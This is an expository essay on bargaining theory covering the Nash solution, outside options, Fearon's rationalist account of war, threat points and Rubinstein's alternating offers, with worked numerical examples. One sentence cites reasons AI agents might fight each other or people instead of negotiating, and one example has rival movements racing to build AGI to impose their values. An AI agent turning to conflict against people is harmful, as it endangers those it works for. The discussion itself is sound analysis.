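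Whether we should use the egalitarian solution depends mainly on what the utility numbers mean. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Rachmilevitch (2012) distinguishes two views: the numbers only describe choices between lotteries, or they have a concrete meaning, such as willingness to pay. Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's fit the first view, while the egalitarian rule needs the second. If a mediator has good reason to think that one unit on Ben's scale is worth as much as one on Ada's, it would be odd to ignore this, but without such a reason, 9.5 is as arbitrary as 61.8.

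Even the Nash solution involves an implicit comparison of the parties' utilities. If we multiply Ben's utility by about 11.5, both parties gain 66.7 at the Nash solution, and no other deal has a higher total. Shapley (1967) generalizes this in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, where an outcome is acceptable only if some scaling of the utilities makes it both equitable and efficient. But this scaling is derived from the bargaining problem itself, so it may not match the comparison a mediator would make after talking to Ada and Ben.

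### Is aversion to risk a weakness?

If Ben's utility equaled his share, all three rules would give him 50 units. When his utility is the square root of his share, the Nash solution gives him 33.3, and with a fourth root it would give him 20. Kıbrıs reports that Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that a party does better against a more risk-averse opponent under both Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's.

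No one takes a risk in this example, because the agreement is a certain split. This counts against the natural explanation, which is that Ben gives up part of the sum because he fears ending up with nothing. Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, note that Roth explains the result by each party's fear that the talks will fail, but that Nash's model does not include the probability of failure. They also point out that when both parties like risk, the Nash solution is a coin toss for the whole sum. How much each party likes risk then makes no difference, even though this outcome, unlike the split, is risky.

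A square root describes both how much less Ben values extra units when he already has many and how he feels about gambles. Volij and Winter separate the two by using Menahem Yaari's dual theory of choice, in which people value money in proportion to its amount but distort probabilities. Suppose Ben treats an even chance as if it were a chance of one in four. He is still indifferent between 25 units for certain and a coin toss for 100, but he now values 50 certain units twice as much as 25. The Nash solution then gives him 50 units, compared with 33.3 with the square root, even though he makes the same choice between the sure thing and the gamble in both cases.

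The result also depends on what the parties are bargaining about. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, show that risk aversion can be an advantage when a deal might leave a party worse off than no deal. Suppose Ben already has 25 units and Ada proposes a venture in which he has an even chance of losing them all. If his utility were proportional to his units, he would join if success left him with 50. If his utility is the square root of his units, he needs 100, so Ada must offer him better terms to get him to join. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, call the link between risk aversion and weak bargaining "highly fragile" and challenge it for cases where one party is more risk-averse than another over almost the whole range of outcomes.

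If the parties have to state their own utilities, Ben can avoid the penalty by claiming that his utility equals his share. This raises his share from 33.3 to 50 if Ada reports her utility truthfully, and from 50 to 66.7 if she claims a square-root utility like Ben's true one. Ada has the same incentive. Crawford and Varian showed in 1979 that under Nash's rule each party does best by appearing as little averse to risk as its ranking of outcomes allows. With a single good, the result is an equal split.

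Ben's smaller share is therefore plausible as a prediction when the talks might break down and Ada knows that he fears this more than she does. It is much harder to defend as a recommendation. An arbitrator can guarantee a deal, so Ben's fear of failure is no reason to award him less. If his utility flattens out because he is poor and the first few units matter most to him, the rule gives fewer units to the person who probably needs them more.

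### Why rankings are not enough

Ben prefers more units to fewer whether his utility is his share or its square root, so he ranks the deals the same way in both cases. Rankings are also easier to find out than utilities, so a rule that used only rankings would be useful. Shapley showed in 1969 that no sensible rule of this kind exists for two parties.

In a problem where the payoffs add up to at most 1 and the disagreement point is (0, 0), we can replace Ada's payoff u₁ with u₁² and Ben's payoff u₂ with 1 − (1 − u₂)². Neither party's ranking changes, because each new payoff increases from 0 to 1 as the old one does. The deal at (0.5, 0.5) moves to (0.25, 0.75), and the deal at (0.8, 0.2) moves to (0.64, 0.36). Every point on the frontier moves to a point on the same frontier, so the set of payoffs as a whole stays the same.

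Suppose a rule picks (0.5, 0.5) before the change. It must pick (0.5, 0.5) afterwards too, because S and d are the same. But if it uses only rankings, it must also pick the same deal as before, and that deal is now at (0.25, 0.75). Only (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) stay in place, so the rule has to give everything to one party or choose disagreement. Kıbrıs explains that similar transformations exist for every two-party problem, so the only rules that use rankings alone are dictatorial rules and the rule of never agreeing. Lahiri (1989), in *The Impossibility of Anonymous Ordinal Solutions for two Person Bargaining Problems*, states the result as a conflict between efficiency, equal treatment of the parties and the use of rankings alone.

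Shapley thought this reflects real bargaining, which tests how badly people want things as well as what they want. In the summary of *Utility comparison and the theory of games* (1988), a reprint of his paper, he adds that the argument does not depend on probabilities. Lotteries are one way to measure how strongly someone prefers one deal to another, but a bargaining rule would need this information even if nothing were left to chance.

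Splitting the units equally requires no utilities, but it isn't a counterexample, because it requires the units and S doesn't contain them. The result fails when there are only finitely many possible deals. If Ada and Ben each rank the same ten deals, a mediator can compare each deal's lower position on the two lists and choose the deal for which that position is highest. Rankings can therefore be enough if the rule also has some information about the deals themselves.

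### A compromise on a common scale

Myerson (1977), in *Two-Person Bargaining Problems and Comparable Utility*, showed that a rule with four properties, one of which concerns sequences of problems, must equalise the parties' gains on some scales that preserve their rankings. The result doesn't specify which scales to use. Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "Multimatum"*, propose one. They score an outcome for each party by the share of all possible outcomes that the party likes no better than that outcome. Their compromise is the outcome that makes the lower of the two scores as high as possible. School assignment systems are often judged in a similar way, by how many people get their first, second or third choice.

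For the 100 units, Ada's score is a/100 and Ben's is (100 − a)/100, so the compromise is 50 units each. Ben's square root does not affect the result, so he loses nothing by being averse to risk. The rule still takes account of priorities, because each party's ranking of bundles reflects them. In the two-resource example with p = 0.8, the compromise gives Ada X and Ben Y, and each party finds this division at least as good as seven eighths of all divisions.

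Parties can bargain over things other than a division of goods. Suppose two parties must choose a policy between 0 and 1, and each prefers policies closer to its own ideal. If their ideals are 0 and 1, the compromise is 0.5. If the second party's ideal moves to 0.5, the compromise moves to 1/3, which each party likes at least as much as two thirds of all policies.

The multimatum is a procedure for reaching this compromise without a mediator who knows what the parties want. Ada first proposes a set of outcomes. Ben can pick one of them, which ends the negotiation, or reply with a set of his own that is at least as large. Ada must then pick an outcome from Ben's set.

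Suppose Ada proposes all the splits that give her between 70 and 100 units. If Ben accepted, he would pick 70 for her and get 30 himself. But he can reply with a set of the same size, the splits that give her between 0 and 30, and she would then take 30, leaving him 70. If she proposes the more generous set from 40 to 100, he accepts and picks 40 for her. Her best proposal is the set from 50 to 100, because Ben can do no better than 50 by accepting or by replying. Echenique and Núñez prove that the procedure leads to their compromise quite generally, provided that both parties choose their best option at every stage and that, at the compromise, each party can still find something slightly better for itself nearby. Although the mediator doesn't need to know the parties' rankings, the parties do, since Ada has to know Ben's ranking to find her best proposal.

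This is consistent with Shapley's result because the rule uses a measure of how large each set of outcomes is. We counted each of the 100 units equally, which seems natural, but if the measure put half its weight on splits that give Ada more than 80 units, the compromise would give her 80. Echenique and Núñez prove that some choice of measure can justify any efficient outcome in which neither party gets its very best. They say the measure should be a natural and accepted way of assessing size, and leave deriving one from first principles to future work. In practice, parties with conflicting interests might well argue about the measure instead of the outcome.

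The theory also requires each party to have few ties in its ranking, so it would not cover the case where Ben wants only a tenth of the total and is indifferent to anything beyond that. It does not account for how strongly each party prefers one outcome to another. If Ben needed 60 units to survive and Ada merely wanted more, the compromise would still be 50 each.

The model also lacks a disagreement point. If Ada could get 70 units elsewhere and Ben 10, both would accept any split that gave her between 70 and 90 units. The compromise would still give her 50, so she would walk away. Echenique and Núñez suggest adding an outside option that either party could choose at any stage, but they have not yet worked out how this would change the result.

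## Power from what each party gets without a deal

The Nash solution gives a party more if it has a better fallback. Suppose Ada and Ben have 100 units to split, their utilities are proportional to their units, and their fallbacks are 40 and 10. Each gets their fallback plus half of the remaining 50 units, so Ada gets 65 and Ben gets 35.

Ada's share rises by half a unit for each unit added to her fallback or taken from Ben's, so she has a reason to worsen his alternatives as well as improve her own. But this calculation is correct only if the 40 and the 10 belong in the disagreement point, and some alternatives to a deal don't belong there.

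### Alternatives that a party has to choose

Suppose Ada and Ben take turns making offers on how to split 100 units, get nothing while they talk, and are equally patient. Without any alternatives, they would split the units equally. Now suppose Ada has an outside option worth 40 units, which she can take only by leaving for good. She could threaten to leave unless Ben gives her 65, but he has no reason to believe her, because she would get 40 by leaving and 50 by staying. They therefore still split the units equally.

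If Ada's option is worth 60, she would rather leave than take 50, so Ben has to offer her at least 60. He doesn't have to offer more, because if she demands 70, he can refuse and offer 60 on his next turn, and she can't do better by leaving. Ada therefore gets 60 and Ben gets 40. Economists call this the outside option principle. An option affects the deal only if it is worth more than the party would otherwise get from the deal, and the party then gets just the value of the option.

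This result is consistent with the 65 and 35 above because the two describe different situations. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, compare two models in which the parties alternate offers. In one, the parties want to settle because they lose by waiting, and in the other because the talks might break down. Each model has a single equilibrium, which approaches a Nash solution as the loss from waiting or the risk of breakdown becomes negligible. But the two models call for different disagreement points.

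Suppose each refusal carries a one-in-ten chance that the talks collapse, which would leave Ada with 40 and Ben with 10. Let x be Ada's share when she makes the offer and y her share when Ben does. Ben offers her just enough to make her indifferent to refusing, so y = 0.9x + 0.1 × 40. Ada likewise offers Ben just enough to make him indifferent, so 100 − x = 0.9(100 − y) + 0.1 × 10. The solution is x = 66.3 and y = 63.7, and both approach 65 as the risk shrinks. Ada's 40 units affect the outcome here, even though she would never choose them over a deal, because the talks might collapse and leave her with them.

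| Ada and Ben have without a deal | Split if the talks may collapse | Split if each can choose to leave |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| 40, 10 | 65, 35 | 50, 50 |
| 60, 10 | 75, 25 | 60, 40 |

When delay pushes the parties to settle, the disagreement point is what each gets while they are still talking. For example, a striking worker may receive strike pay worth 20 units and have the option of another job worth 40. If her employer earns nothing during the strike, the strike pay raises her share of 100 units from 50 to 60, while the other job adds nothing. To strengthen her position, a union would do better to increase the strike pay than to improve the job offer, unless it could raise the offer above 60.

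So far, the outside option has been a fixed amount, but it is often a negotiation with someone else. In *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, a seller can trade with one of two buyers who value the good differently. If they value it at 100 and 60, the principle predicts that patient parties will trade at a price of 60. If they value it at 100 and 40, it predicts 50. These prices hold in equilibria where people respond only to the current situation. But if their choices can also depend on past offers, the seller can get any price between 50 and 100. The principle is therefore more reliable for a standing offer at a known price than for a rival buyer the seller has yet to bargain with.

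### How people use a good alternative

Economists often used to treat outside options as the disagreement payoffs in the Nash solution. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, tested this practice against the outside option principle, under which an option is irrelevant unless the bargainer would otherwise leave to take it. They report that the principle performed well by comparison.

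An equal split is weak evidence for the principle when Ada's option is worth less than half the total. She and Ben might have worked out that her threat to leave is empty, or they might think equal splits are fair. Options worth more than half are more informative. Suppose Ada's option is worth 60 out of a total of 100, and Ben's is worth nothing. The principle predicts that she gets 60, and the conventional method predicts 80. If they insist on an equal split, they will fail to agree.

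Other experiments are less favourable to the theory. In *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, Kahn and Murnighan (1993) varied the players' outside options, the cost of delay, the chance that the game would end and who moved first. The results largely refuted the theory's predictions, and the players often wasted part of what they could have gained together. People who had no outside option asked for more than the theory says they should, and opponents who did have one seemed to expect this. Still, behaviour tended to differ more between games when the theory predicted a larger difference.

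In *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) had subjects earn their disagreement payoffs rather than be assigned them, which might make people more willing to use them as leverage. About a quarter of the time, one bargainer's disagreement payoff was more than half the amount being split, so an equal split would have left that person worse off than no deal. Subjects still responded less to their disagreement payoffs than the theory predicts, both when they made simultaneous demands and when they bargained freely.

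People can also gain from an alternative that in theory is worth nothing. Zwick and Mak, in *Gaming with Fairness*, describe an experiment by Weg and Zwick in which two people divided $20. Each round without agreement cost one of them $2.00 and the other $0.10. In theory, the person with the lower cost gets virtually everything, because delay costs the other more. In some games, the players could also quit, in which case both got nothing and still owed their costs so far. The option to quit should make no difference, since quitting is worse than accepting almost any offer.

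The right to quit made a large difference, even though the high-cost players used it only 4 times in 108 games. Among low-cost players making the opening offer for the third time, the highest quarter of demands were for at least $18 when nobody could quit and at least $14 when quitting was possible. The low-cost player got at least 80% of the money in 59% of these games when nobody could quit, and in none of them when quitting was possible.

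One plausible explanation is that quitting was worth more to them than its money value, because rejecting an insulting offer also meant avoiding unfair treatment. Low-cost players who expected this would have asked for less. Zwick and Mak suggest that how readily people exploit an advantage depends on where it comes from, and that settlements usually fall between the theoretical prediction and an equal split. The money each party would get without a deal may therefore predict which party gets more, but not reliably how much more.

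### Power as the chance of winning a fight

Sometimes the alternative to a deal is a fight in which the winner takes everything. Let w be Ada's chance of winning, and let c₁ and c₂ be what she and Ben each lose by fighting, whoever wins, as fractions of what is at stake. If neither minds risk, a fight is worth w − c₁ to Ada and 1 − w − c₂ to Ben. Ada accepts any share of at least w − c₁. Ben accepts any share of at least 1 − w − c₂, which leaves Ada at most w + c₂. Both therefore accept any deal that gives Ada a share between w − c₁ and w + c₂.

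If Ada has a 0.8 chance of winning and fighting costs each side 0.1, fighting is worth 0.7 to her and 0.1 to Ben, so both will accept a deal only if her share is between 0.7 and 0.9. This range is as wide as the two costs combined. Fearon (1995) uses this model in *Rationalist explanations for war* to show that rational states should nearly always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to war. He compares it to two people dividing $100 who can each pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with even odds. Each expects $30 from fighting, so both would do better with any split that gives each of them at least $31.

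The Nash solution is the middle of the range, where Ada's share is w + (c₂ − c₁)/2. If both sides have equal costs, this is her chance of winning. If her cost is 0.05 and Ben's is 0.15, the range runs from 0.75 to 0.95 and she gets 0.85, though her chance of winning is still 0.8. A side can therefore gain bargaining power by lowering its own cost of war or raising its opponent's, even if its chance of winning stays the same.

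Fearon measures costs relative to the stakes, so two states with little to win from each other have high costs even if a war would do little damage. The cost terms c₁ and c₂ therefore depend on how much each side cares about the issue, so we can't infer them from a military budget.

Fearon argues that many explanations of war overlook the possibility of a settlement. Both sides will suffer losses in a war, so an explanation has to show why they did not agree to the likely result beforehand and avoid those losses. The lack of a world government to prevent states from fighting does not explain this, and neither does the fact that both sides expect to gain more from war than from the status quo. Fearon's own result depends on three assumptions.

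One assumption is that there is a true probability that Ada will win. If both sides are too optimistic, they may see no acceptable deal even though one exists. Suppose Ada thinks her chance of winning is 0.8 and Ben thinks his is 0.5. If fighting costs each of them 0.1, she wants at least 0.7 and he wants at least 0.4. That adds up to 1.1, but there is only 1 to divide. Fearon points out that rational leaders should know that at least one of them is wrong, but each has a reason to exaggerate their strength, so talking may not settle who is wrong.

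Fearon also assumes that neither side likes risk. Risk aversion widens the range, because a risk-averse side will accept a smaller share to avoid the uncertainty of a fight. If Ada's utility is the square root of her share and a fight gives her an expected utility of 0.7, she would settle for a share of 0.49. A leader who enjoys gambling might refuse every settlement, but Fearon doubts that many leaders have been so fond of risk.

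Finally, the parties must be able to divide what they are fighting over. The Franco-Prussian war grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which couldn't be divided. Fearon thinks that parties can usually get around this problem with payments, links to other issues or lotteries, and mentions that Mafia families have allocated construction contracts by lot. What then needs explaining is why parties don't use these solutions. Alternating kings, for instance, would have broken too many conventions to be acceptable at home.

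Powell (2006) argues that a range of acceptable deals exists even when the parties can't divide the issue. This seems right, since a lottery with the same odds as the war would avoid the damage of fighting, although something would have to hold the loser to the result. Powell also finds that large, rapid shifts in power can lead to war.

Suppose Ada and Ben divide one unit today and another tomorrow. A fight today would settle both divisions, and each side would lose 0.2 in total by fighting. Ada's chance of winning today is 0.8, so fighting is worth 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.4 to her. Tomorrow her chance will be only 0.2, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. Ben could then expect 0.7 from a fight, so he will give her at most 0.3. Even if he gives her all of today's unit, she gets only 1.3 in total, so she does better by fighting now. Both would prefer a deal that gave her 0.8 each day, but Ben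 can't bind himself today to keep that promise tomorrow, when he will be stronger. The AI Safety Book lists shifts in power, poor information and indivisible issues among the reasons AI agents might fight each other or people instead of negotiating.

### A compromise between two ideologies

In Tomasik's main example of rival moral movements, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, while animal welfarists want to reduce the suffering of wild animals even if this destroys most habitats. They are racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, which would let the winner impose its values on the future. Winning is worth 100 to either side and losing 0, so if they are equally matched, each expects 50 from the race.

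Both sides can do better by compromising. The ecologists may care more about the variety of species and about large, majestic animals than about the number of termites. The welfarists could remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, and keep some of every species. If each side values this compromise at 60% of complete victory, both prefer it to an even chance of winning everything. Like Ada and Ben, who would otherwise toss a coin for X and Y, they gain from their different priorities even if fighting itself would harm neither side.

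To find a precise agreement, we can use Tomasik's illustrative formula for the frontier. If W is the welfarists' payoff, the most that the ecologists can get is

E = 100 − W²/100

The ecologists lose only 4 points when the welfarists gain their first 20, but lose 36 when the welfarists gain their last 20. At equal odds, the Nash solution maximizes (W − 50)(E − 50). Substituting the formula for E and setting the derivative to zero gives 3W² − 100W − 5000 = 0, so W is 60.8 and E is 63.1.

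If the ecologists instead have an 80% chance of winning, the fallbacks are 80 for them and 20 for the welfarists. The equation becomes 3W² − 40W − 2000 = 0, and the solution moves to W = 33.3 and E = 88.9. Tomasik checks the frontier in steps of two points and reports about 34 and 88. The same calculation works when the welfarists are the stronger side.

| Ecologists' chance of winning | Expected from a fight (ecologists, welfarists) | Nash solution | Gains from agreement |
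|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50, 50 | 63.1, 60.8 | 13.1, 10.8 |
| 0.8 | 80, 20 | 88.9, 33.3 | 8.9, 13.3 |
| 0.2 | 20, 80 | 28.1, 84.8 | 8.1, 4.8 |

Both sides gain in every row, but the agreement depends heavily on power. When the ecologists' odds rise from 0.5 to 0.8, their payoff rises by 26 points and the welfarists' falls by 27. A different bargaining rule would make little difference, because at 80–20 odds the ecologists would accept only deals that leave the welfarists with 44.7 or less, while at equal odds the welfarists would insist on at least 50. Tomasik concludes that such compromises necessarily give more weight to the more powerful side, even though this conflicts with the intuition that everyone deserves an equal say.

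In his account, power depends on more than the odds of winning. Suppose his paperclip group is twice as likely to win as his staple group. If each unit of resources makes either one paperclip or one staple, a division in proportion to power gives the staple group a third of the resources. Now suppose someone invents a staple that can hold paperclips. The staple group can offer to make its staples this way, but only if it gets more than a third.

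For example, if every unit of staples can hold half a unit of paperclips without using extra resources, then when the staple group gets s units, the paperclip group gets 1 − s directly and 0.5s inside the staples, for a total of 1 − 0.5s. With fallbacks of 1/3 for the staple group and 2/3 for the paperclip group, the Nash solution gives them 0.5 and 0.75. Both groups get more than their fallbacks, and the staple group, which can help the other without making fewer staples, gains twice as many units.

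A compromise of this kind requires the parties to agree on their odds. Tomasik recalls that in 2008 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that charities on opposite sides of the gun control debate redirect offsetting amounts of money to a cause they both support. One possible reason this has not caught on is that a dollar may achieve more on one side than on the other. The less effective charity would then have to admit this and contribute more than one dollar for each dollar the other side gives.

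The odds can also change. Tomasik thinks the movement to reduce wild animal suffering is small but could grow considerably, so he would not want it to settle early for small concessions. He compares this to a start-up deciding whether to sell. Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010, and two years later its market value was lower than that. Waiting is risky for a movement too, and its members are probably not the best judges of its prospects.

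### Choosing a threat before the talks

The parties did not choose their fallbacks in the examples so far, but in Nash's 1953 theory they do. Each side first commits to a threat, which is what it will do if the talks fail. The two threats together determine the disagreement point, and the parties then reach the Nash solution for that point.

The calculation is simple when the parties can pay each other in money that both value in proportion to its amount. Let M be the largest total they can produce together, and let a and b be what Ada and Ben would get if both carried out their threats. At the Nash solution, Ada's payoff is

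a + (M − a − b)/2 = M/2 + (a − b)/2

and Ben's is M/2 − (a − b)/2. Since neither can change M, Ada wants a threat that makes a − b as large as possible, while Ben wants to make it as small as possible. The choice of threats is therefore a contest over the difference between their payoffs, in which whatever one side wins the other loses. Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai, who examined this solution in 2013, named it the coco value, short for cooperative–competitive value. It gives each party half of the joint maximum, plus or minus half of the lead that one side can secure in the contest.

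For example, suppose Ada and Ben can each either work or disrupt the other's work. Disruption by Ada lowers her payoff by 10 and Ben's by 40, while disruption by Ben lowers his payoff by 10 and Ada's by 20. The table shows Ada's payoff first.

| | Ben works | Ben disrupts |
|---|---|---|
| Ada works | 40, 40 | 20, 30 |
| Ada disrupts | 30, 0 | 10, −10 |

They produce the most when both work, so M is 80. In the contest, Ada's lead is 0 if both work, 30 if only she disrupts, −10 if only Ben does and 20 if both do. Each does better in the contest by disrupting, whatever the other does, so both would disrupt and Ada's lead would be 20. The coco value therefore gives Ada 40 + 10 = 50 and Ben 40 − 10 = 30. Under the deal, both work and Ben pays Ada 10.

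Neither Ada nor Ben disrupts anything in the end, and neither would want to if bargaining were impossible, because disruption always leaves the person who does it 10 units worse off. Ada gets her 10 extra units only because she can hurt Ben more than he can hurt her.

### Should the power to harm count?

The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite used similar reasoning in the 1950s to recommend a fair arrangement for two musicians in neighbouring flats. Luke plays the piano and Matthew the trumpet, and they disturb each other if they play at the same time. Luke would rather have silence than both instruments at once, while Matthew would rather have both than silence. Matthew can therefore make a more effective threat to play regardless, and Braithwaite's solution gives him more evenings to play than Luke. John Rawls objected that this threat advantage is no basis for a fair division, since minding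 the noise less doesn't make Matthew need or deserve more evenings.

Rules of this kind also affect what people do before they bargain. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, an online essay by Diffractor, points out that the coco value encourages everyone to develop worse ways to hurt their opponents, even if they never use them. If Ada acquires an option that costs her nothing to use and that Ben would pay $1,000 to avoid, her lead in the contest grows by $1,000 and she can demand $500 from him. If the option cost $300 to develop, she would still gain $200, but she and Ben together would be $300 poorer.

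Diffractor traces the problem to one of the axioms behind the coco value, which requires that a party never lose by having more actions to choose from. The game of Chicken shows why we might doubt this axiom. Two drivers race towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. A driver whose car has no steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent will swerve. If the car is given a steering wheel, the opponent can demand that this driver swerve some of the time.

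The axiom matters because the argument for the coco value starts from a case where Ada can only disrupt, and Ben would sensibly pay her to accept a deal. The axiom then implies that she must get at least as much when she can also work, so Ben has to pay her even though she is free not to harm him. But he can reasonably treat the two cases differently. Someone might help a neighbour pay to quieten an old factory, yet refuse to pay a neighbour who bought a siren in order to be paid not to use it.

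Diffractor therefore proposes that each side's fallback should be its best response to the other's, assuming the talks really have failed. In the example, both Ada and Ben would then work, so each would get 40 without a deal, and Ada gets no extra payment. The proposal also lets the parties coordinate their fallbacks with a shared random signal, as drivers do with a traffic light, as long as neither could gain by ignoring it. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium.

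This is an attractive way to exclude threats that a party makes only because the other side fears them. But, as Diffractor acknowledges, there are often many correlated equilibria. Suppose each musician would rather listen to the other than have both play at once. Then Matthew playing while Luke listens is one equilibrium, and the reverse is another. They could also toss a coin each evening, which seems fair and does not depend on who minds the noise less. But nothing in the proposal requires the coin toss, and the choice of equilibrium may matter as much as the threats did.

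Under the proposal, a party can still gain some power from being able to harm the other. If disrupting Ben gave Ada 45 instead of 30, it would be her best response, and the fallbacks would be 45 for her and 0 for him. With M still at 80, she would get 62.5 and he would get 17.5. Ben would get less because Ada could benefit from harming him, and Rawls's objection seems to apply to this too. A commenter on Diffractor's essay notes that parties would also have an incentive to change their preferences before they bargain. Ada would gain 22.5 units by coming to enjoy disruption, or perhaps by convincing Ben that she does.

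The main argument for taking threats into account is that an agreement that ignores them may not last. Suppose an arbitrator awards Ada and Ben 40 each. Ada can then announce that she will disrupt Ben's work unless he gives her 10. If he believes her, he will agree, since he would lose 40 from the disruption. The same commenter argues that agents who can choose their policy in advance should choose whichever one gives them the most, and that this policy may well include doing harm if the talks fail. Ada's threat would then be plausible, and she would have a reason to reject a rule that ignores it.

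This argument depends on Ben giving in. If he refuses and Ada carries out her threat, she gets 30 instead of 40. If he pays, she gets 50. So threatening him is worthwhile only if he gives in more than half the time, and if he has a firm policy of never paying, she does better to leave him alone. Which of them can commit more firmly depends on their characters and circumstances, which the table of payoffs doesn't include.

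The commenter also suggests defining the disagreement point as whatever actually happens when bargaining breaks down. This would exclude empty threats and include real ones. But parties who always agree never find out what would have happened without a deal, so the commenter proposes relying on cases where talks fail. These cases could be misleading, because they may involve unusually stubborn or hostile people.

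Laws can reduce the conflict between fairness and stability by changing what the parties can threaten. If Ada and Ben each had to pay the state a fine of 30 for disruption, Ada would no longer gain a lead by disrupting Ben's work, and even the coco value would give them 40 each. An arbitrator who ignores threats would then recommend an agreement that the parties have no reason to upset. Between states, or between rival movements like Tomasik's, there may be nobody to collect the fine. An equal division may still be fair in those cases, but it is a poor prediction of what the parties will agree to.

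## Power from patience, and when power changes the deal

A party with a poor fallback can still do well if it is in no hurry. Someone who has to sell a house this month will usually accept less than someone who can sell next year, even if neither has found another buyer. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, Rubinstein (1982) worked out how much a party gains from patience when two parties take turns making offers.

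### Alternating offers

Suppose Ada and Ben are dividing one unit of a good. Neither has an alternative to a deal with the other, and they get nothing until they agree. Ada proposes a split. If Ben accepts, the talks end. If he refuses, he proposes a split in the next round, and they keep taking turns until one accepts, with no limit on the number of rounds. A share that arrives one round later is worth δ₁ times as much to Ada and δ₂ times as much to Ben, where both numbers lie between 0 and 1. If δ₁ is 0.9, a share of 0.5 in the next round is worth 0.45 to Ada now. The more patient party has the larger δ.

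Empty threats could support any split here, as in the demand game. Ben might threaten to refuse anything below 0.8, and if Ada believed him, she would do best to offer him 0.8. But if she offered 0.75 and δ₂ was 0.8, he would do better to accept, because 0.8 in the next round is worth only 0.64 to him now. Rubinstein therefore considers only subgame-perfect equilibria, in which each party's plan is its best choice at every stage of the talks, including stages they never reach.

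Let M be Ada's share when she makes the offer, and N Ben's share when he does. If Ben refuses Ada's offer, he gets N one round later, which is worth δ₂N to him now. He would refuse anything less, and she has no reason to offer more, so 1 − M = δ₂N. For the same reason, 1 − N = δ₁M. Substituting for N gives M = 1 − δ₂(1 − δ₁M), and therefore

M = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂)

| Ada's δ | Ben's δ | Ada's share if she offers first | Ada's share if Ben offers first |
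|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

The party that receives the first offer accepts it, so nobody waits, but how much each party would lose by waiting still determines the split. Going first helps a little, because the other party would have to wait a round before making a counteroffer.

This calculation assumes that a party gets the same share every time it makes an offer. A 1989 survey by Binmore and colleagues gives a proof by Shaked and Sutton that doesn't need this assumption. Suppose δ₁ is 0.9 and δ₂ is 0.8, and let m be the least that Ada gets in any equilibrium when she offers first. When Ben makes the offer, he can't get more than 1 − 0.9m, because Ada could refuse and get at least m a round later. He will therefore accept any offer from her above 0.8(1 − 0.9m), so m is at least 1 − 0.8(1 − 0.9m). Solving for m shows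 that it is at least about 0.71. The same steps, starting from the most that Ada can get, show that she never gets more than about 0.71.

The result is less secure when the parties can divide the good only into whole units. Suppose there are 100 units, both δs are 0.995, and both parties expect a split of 70 for Ada and 30 for Ben whoever makes the offer. If Ada offers Ben 29, he refuses, because 30 units in the next round are worth 29.85 to him now. The same reasoning supports any other split, so the model again doesn't determine the outcome. Binmore and colleagues think that people usually distinguish amounts of money more finely than losses from delay, in which case the problem doesn't arise. The problem is harder to avoid with three parties. In an example by Shaked, three equally patient parties take turns proposing, and every division is an equilibrium outcome if δ is at least 0.5.

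The split also depends on the form the losses from delay take. Suppose Ada loses 1 unit out of 100 each round and Ben loses 2, however much they eventually get. Ben then accepts N − 2 and Ada accepts M − 1, so M = 100 − (N − 2) and N = 100 − (M − 1). Together these give M = M + 1, which is impossible. Each time we repeat this reasoning, Ada can ask for one more unit, until she has all 100. If the losses are swapped, she gets only 1 unit, even when she offers first. A small difference in fixed losses therefore determines almost the whole split, whereas a small difference in δ changes it only slightly when rounds are long enough for delay to matter.

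### From patience to a bargaining weight

Suppose delay reduces the value of a deal at a rate of 10% a month for Ada and 20% a month for Ben. If a round lasts τ months, δ₁ is e^(−0.1τ) and δ₂ is e^(−0.2τ).

| Length of a round | Ada's share if she offers first | Ada's share if Ben offers first |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.699 | 0.633 |
| One day | 0.668 | 0.666 |
| One hour | 0.667 | 0.667 |

As the rounds become shorter, the advantage of going first disappears, but the advantage of being more patient remains. If ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the two monthly rates, Ada's share approaches ρ₂/(ρ₁ + ρ₂), which is two thirds here. The Nash solution gives the same split when Ada's bargaining weight is 2/3.

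The connection also holds for curved frontiers. Ada is indifferent between accepting Ben's offer now and getting her own offer a round later, so her payoff is e^(ρ₁τ) times as large under her own offer as under his. Likewise, Ben's payoff is e^(ρ₂τ) times as large under his own offer as under hers. The product of Ada's payoff to the power 1/ρ₁ and Ben's to the power 1/ρ₂ is therefore the same for both offers, because moving from Ben's offer to Ada's multiplies the first factor by e^τ and divides the second by e^τ. The deal with the largest product lies between the two offers, and both offers approach it as the rounds become shorter. With rates of 0.1 for Ada and 0.2 for Ben, the powers are 10 and 5, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 2/3 and 1/3.

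The 1989 survey combines impatience with the risk of breakdown that Binmore and colleagues (1986) studied. If the talks collapse at a rate of λ a month, each party's weight is proportional to 1/(λ + ρ), where ρ is its rate of impatience. Ada's weight is 0.67 without this risk, 0.60 if the talks would collapse after ten months on average, and 0.52 if after one month. Both parties face the same risk of collapse, so when collapse is likely to come soon, the difference in their patience hardly matters.

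The disagreement point also changes. If a collapse would leave Ada with 40 units, they count as λ/(λ + ρ₁) times 40, which is 20 units when λ is 0.1. They count in full only when the risk of collapse is much greater than her impatience.

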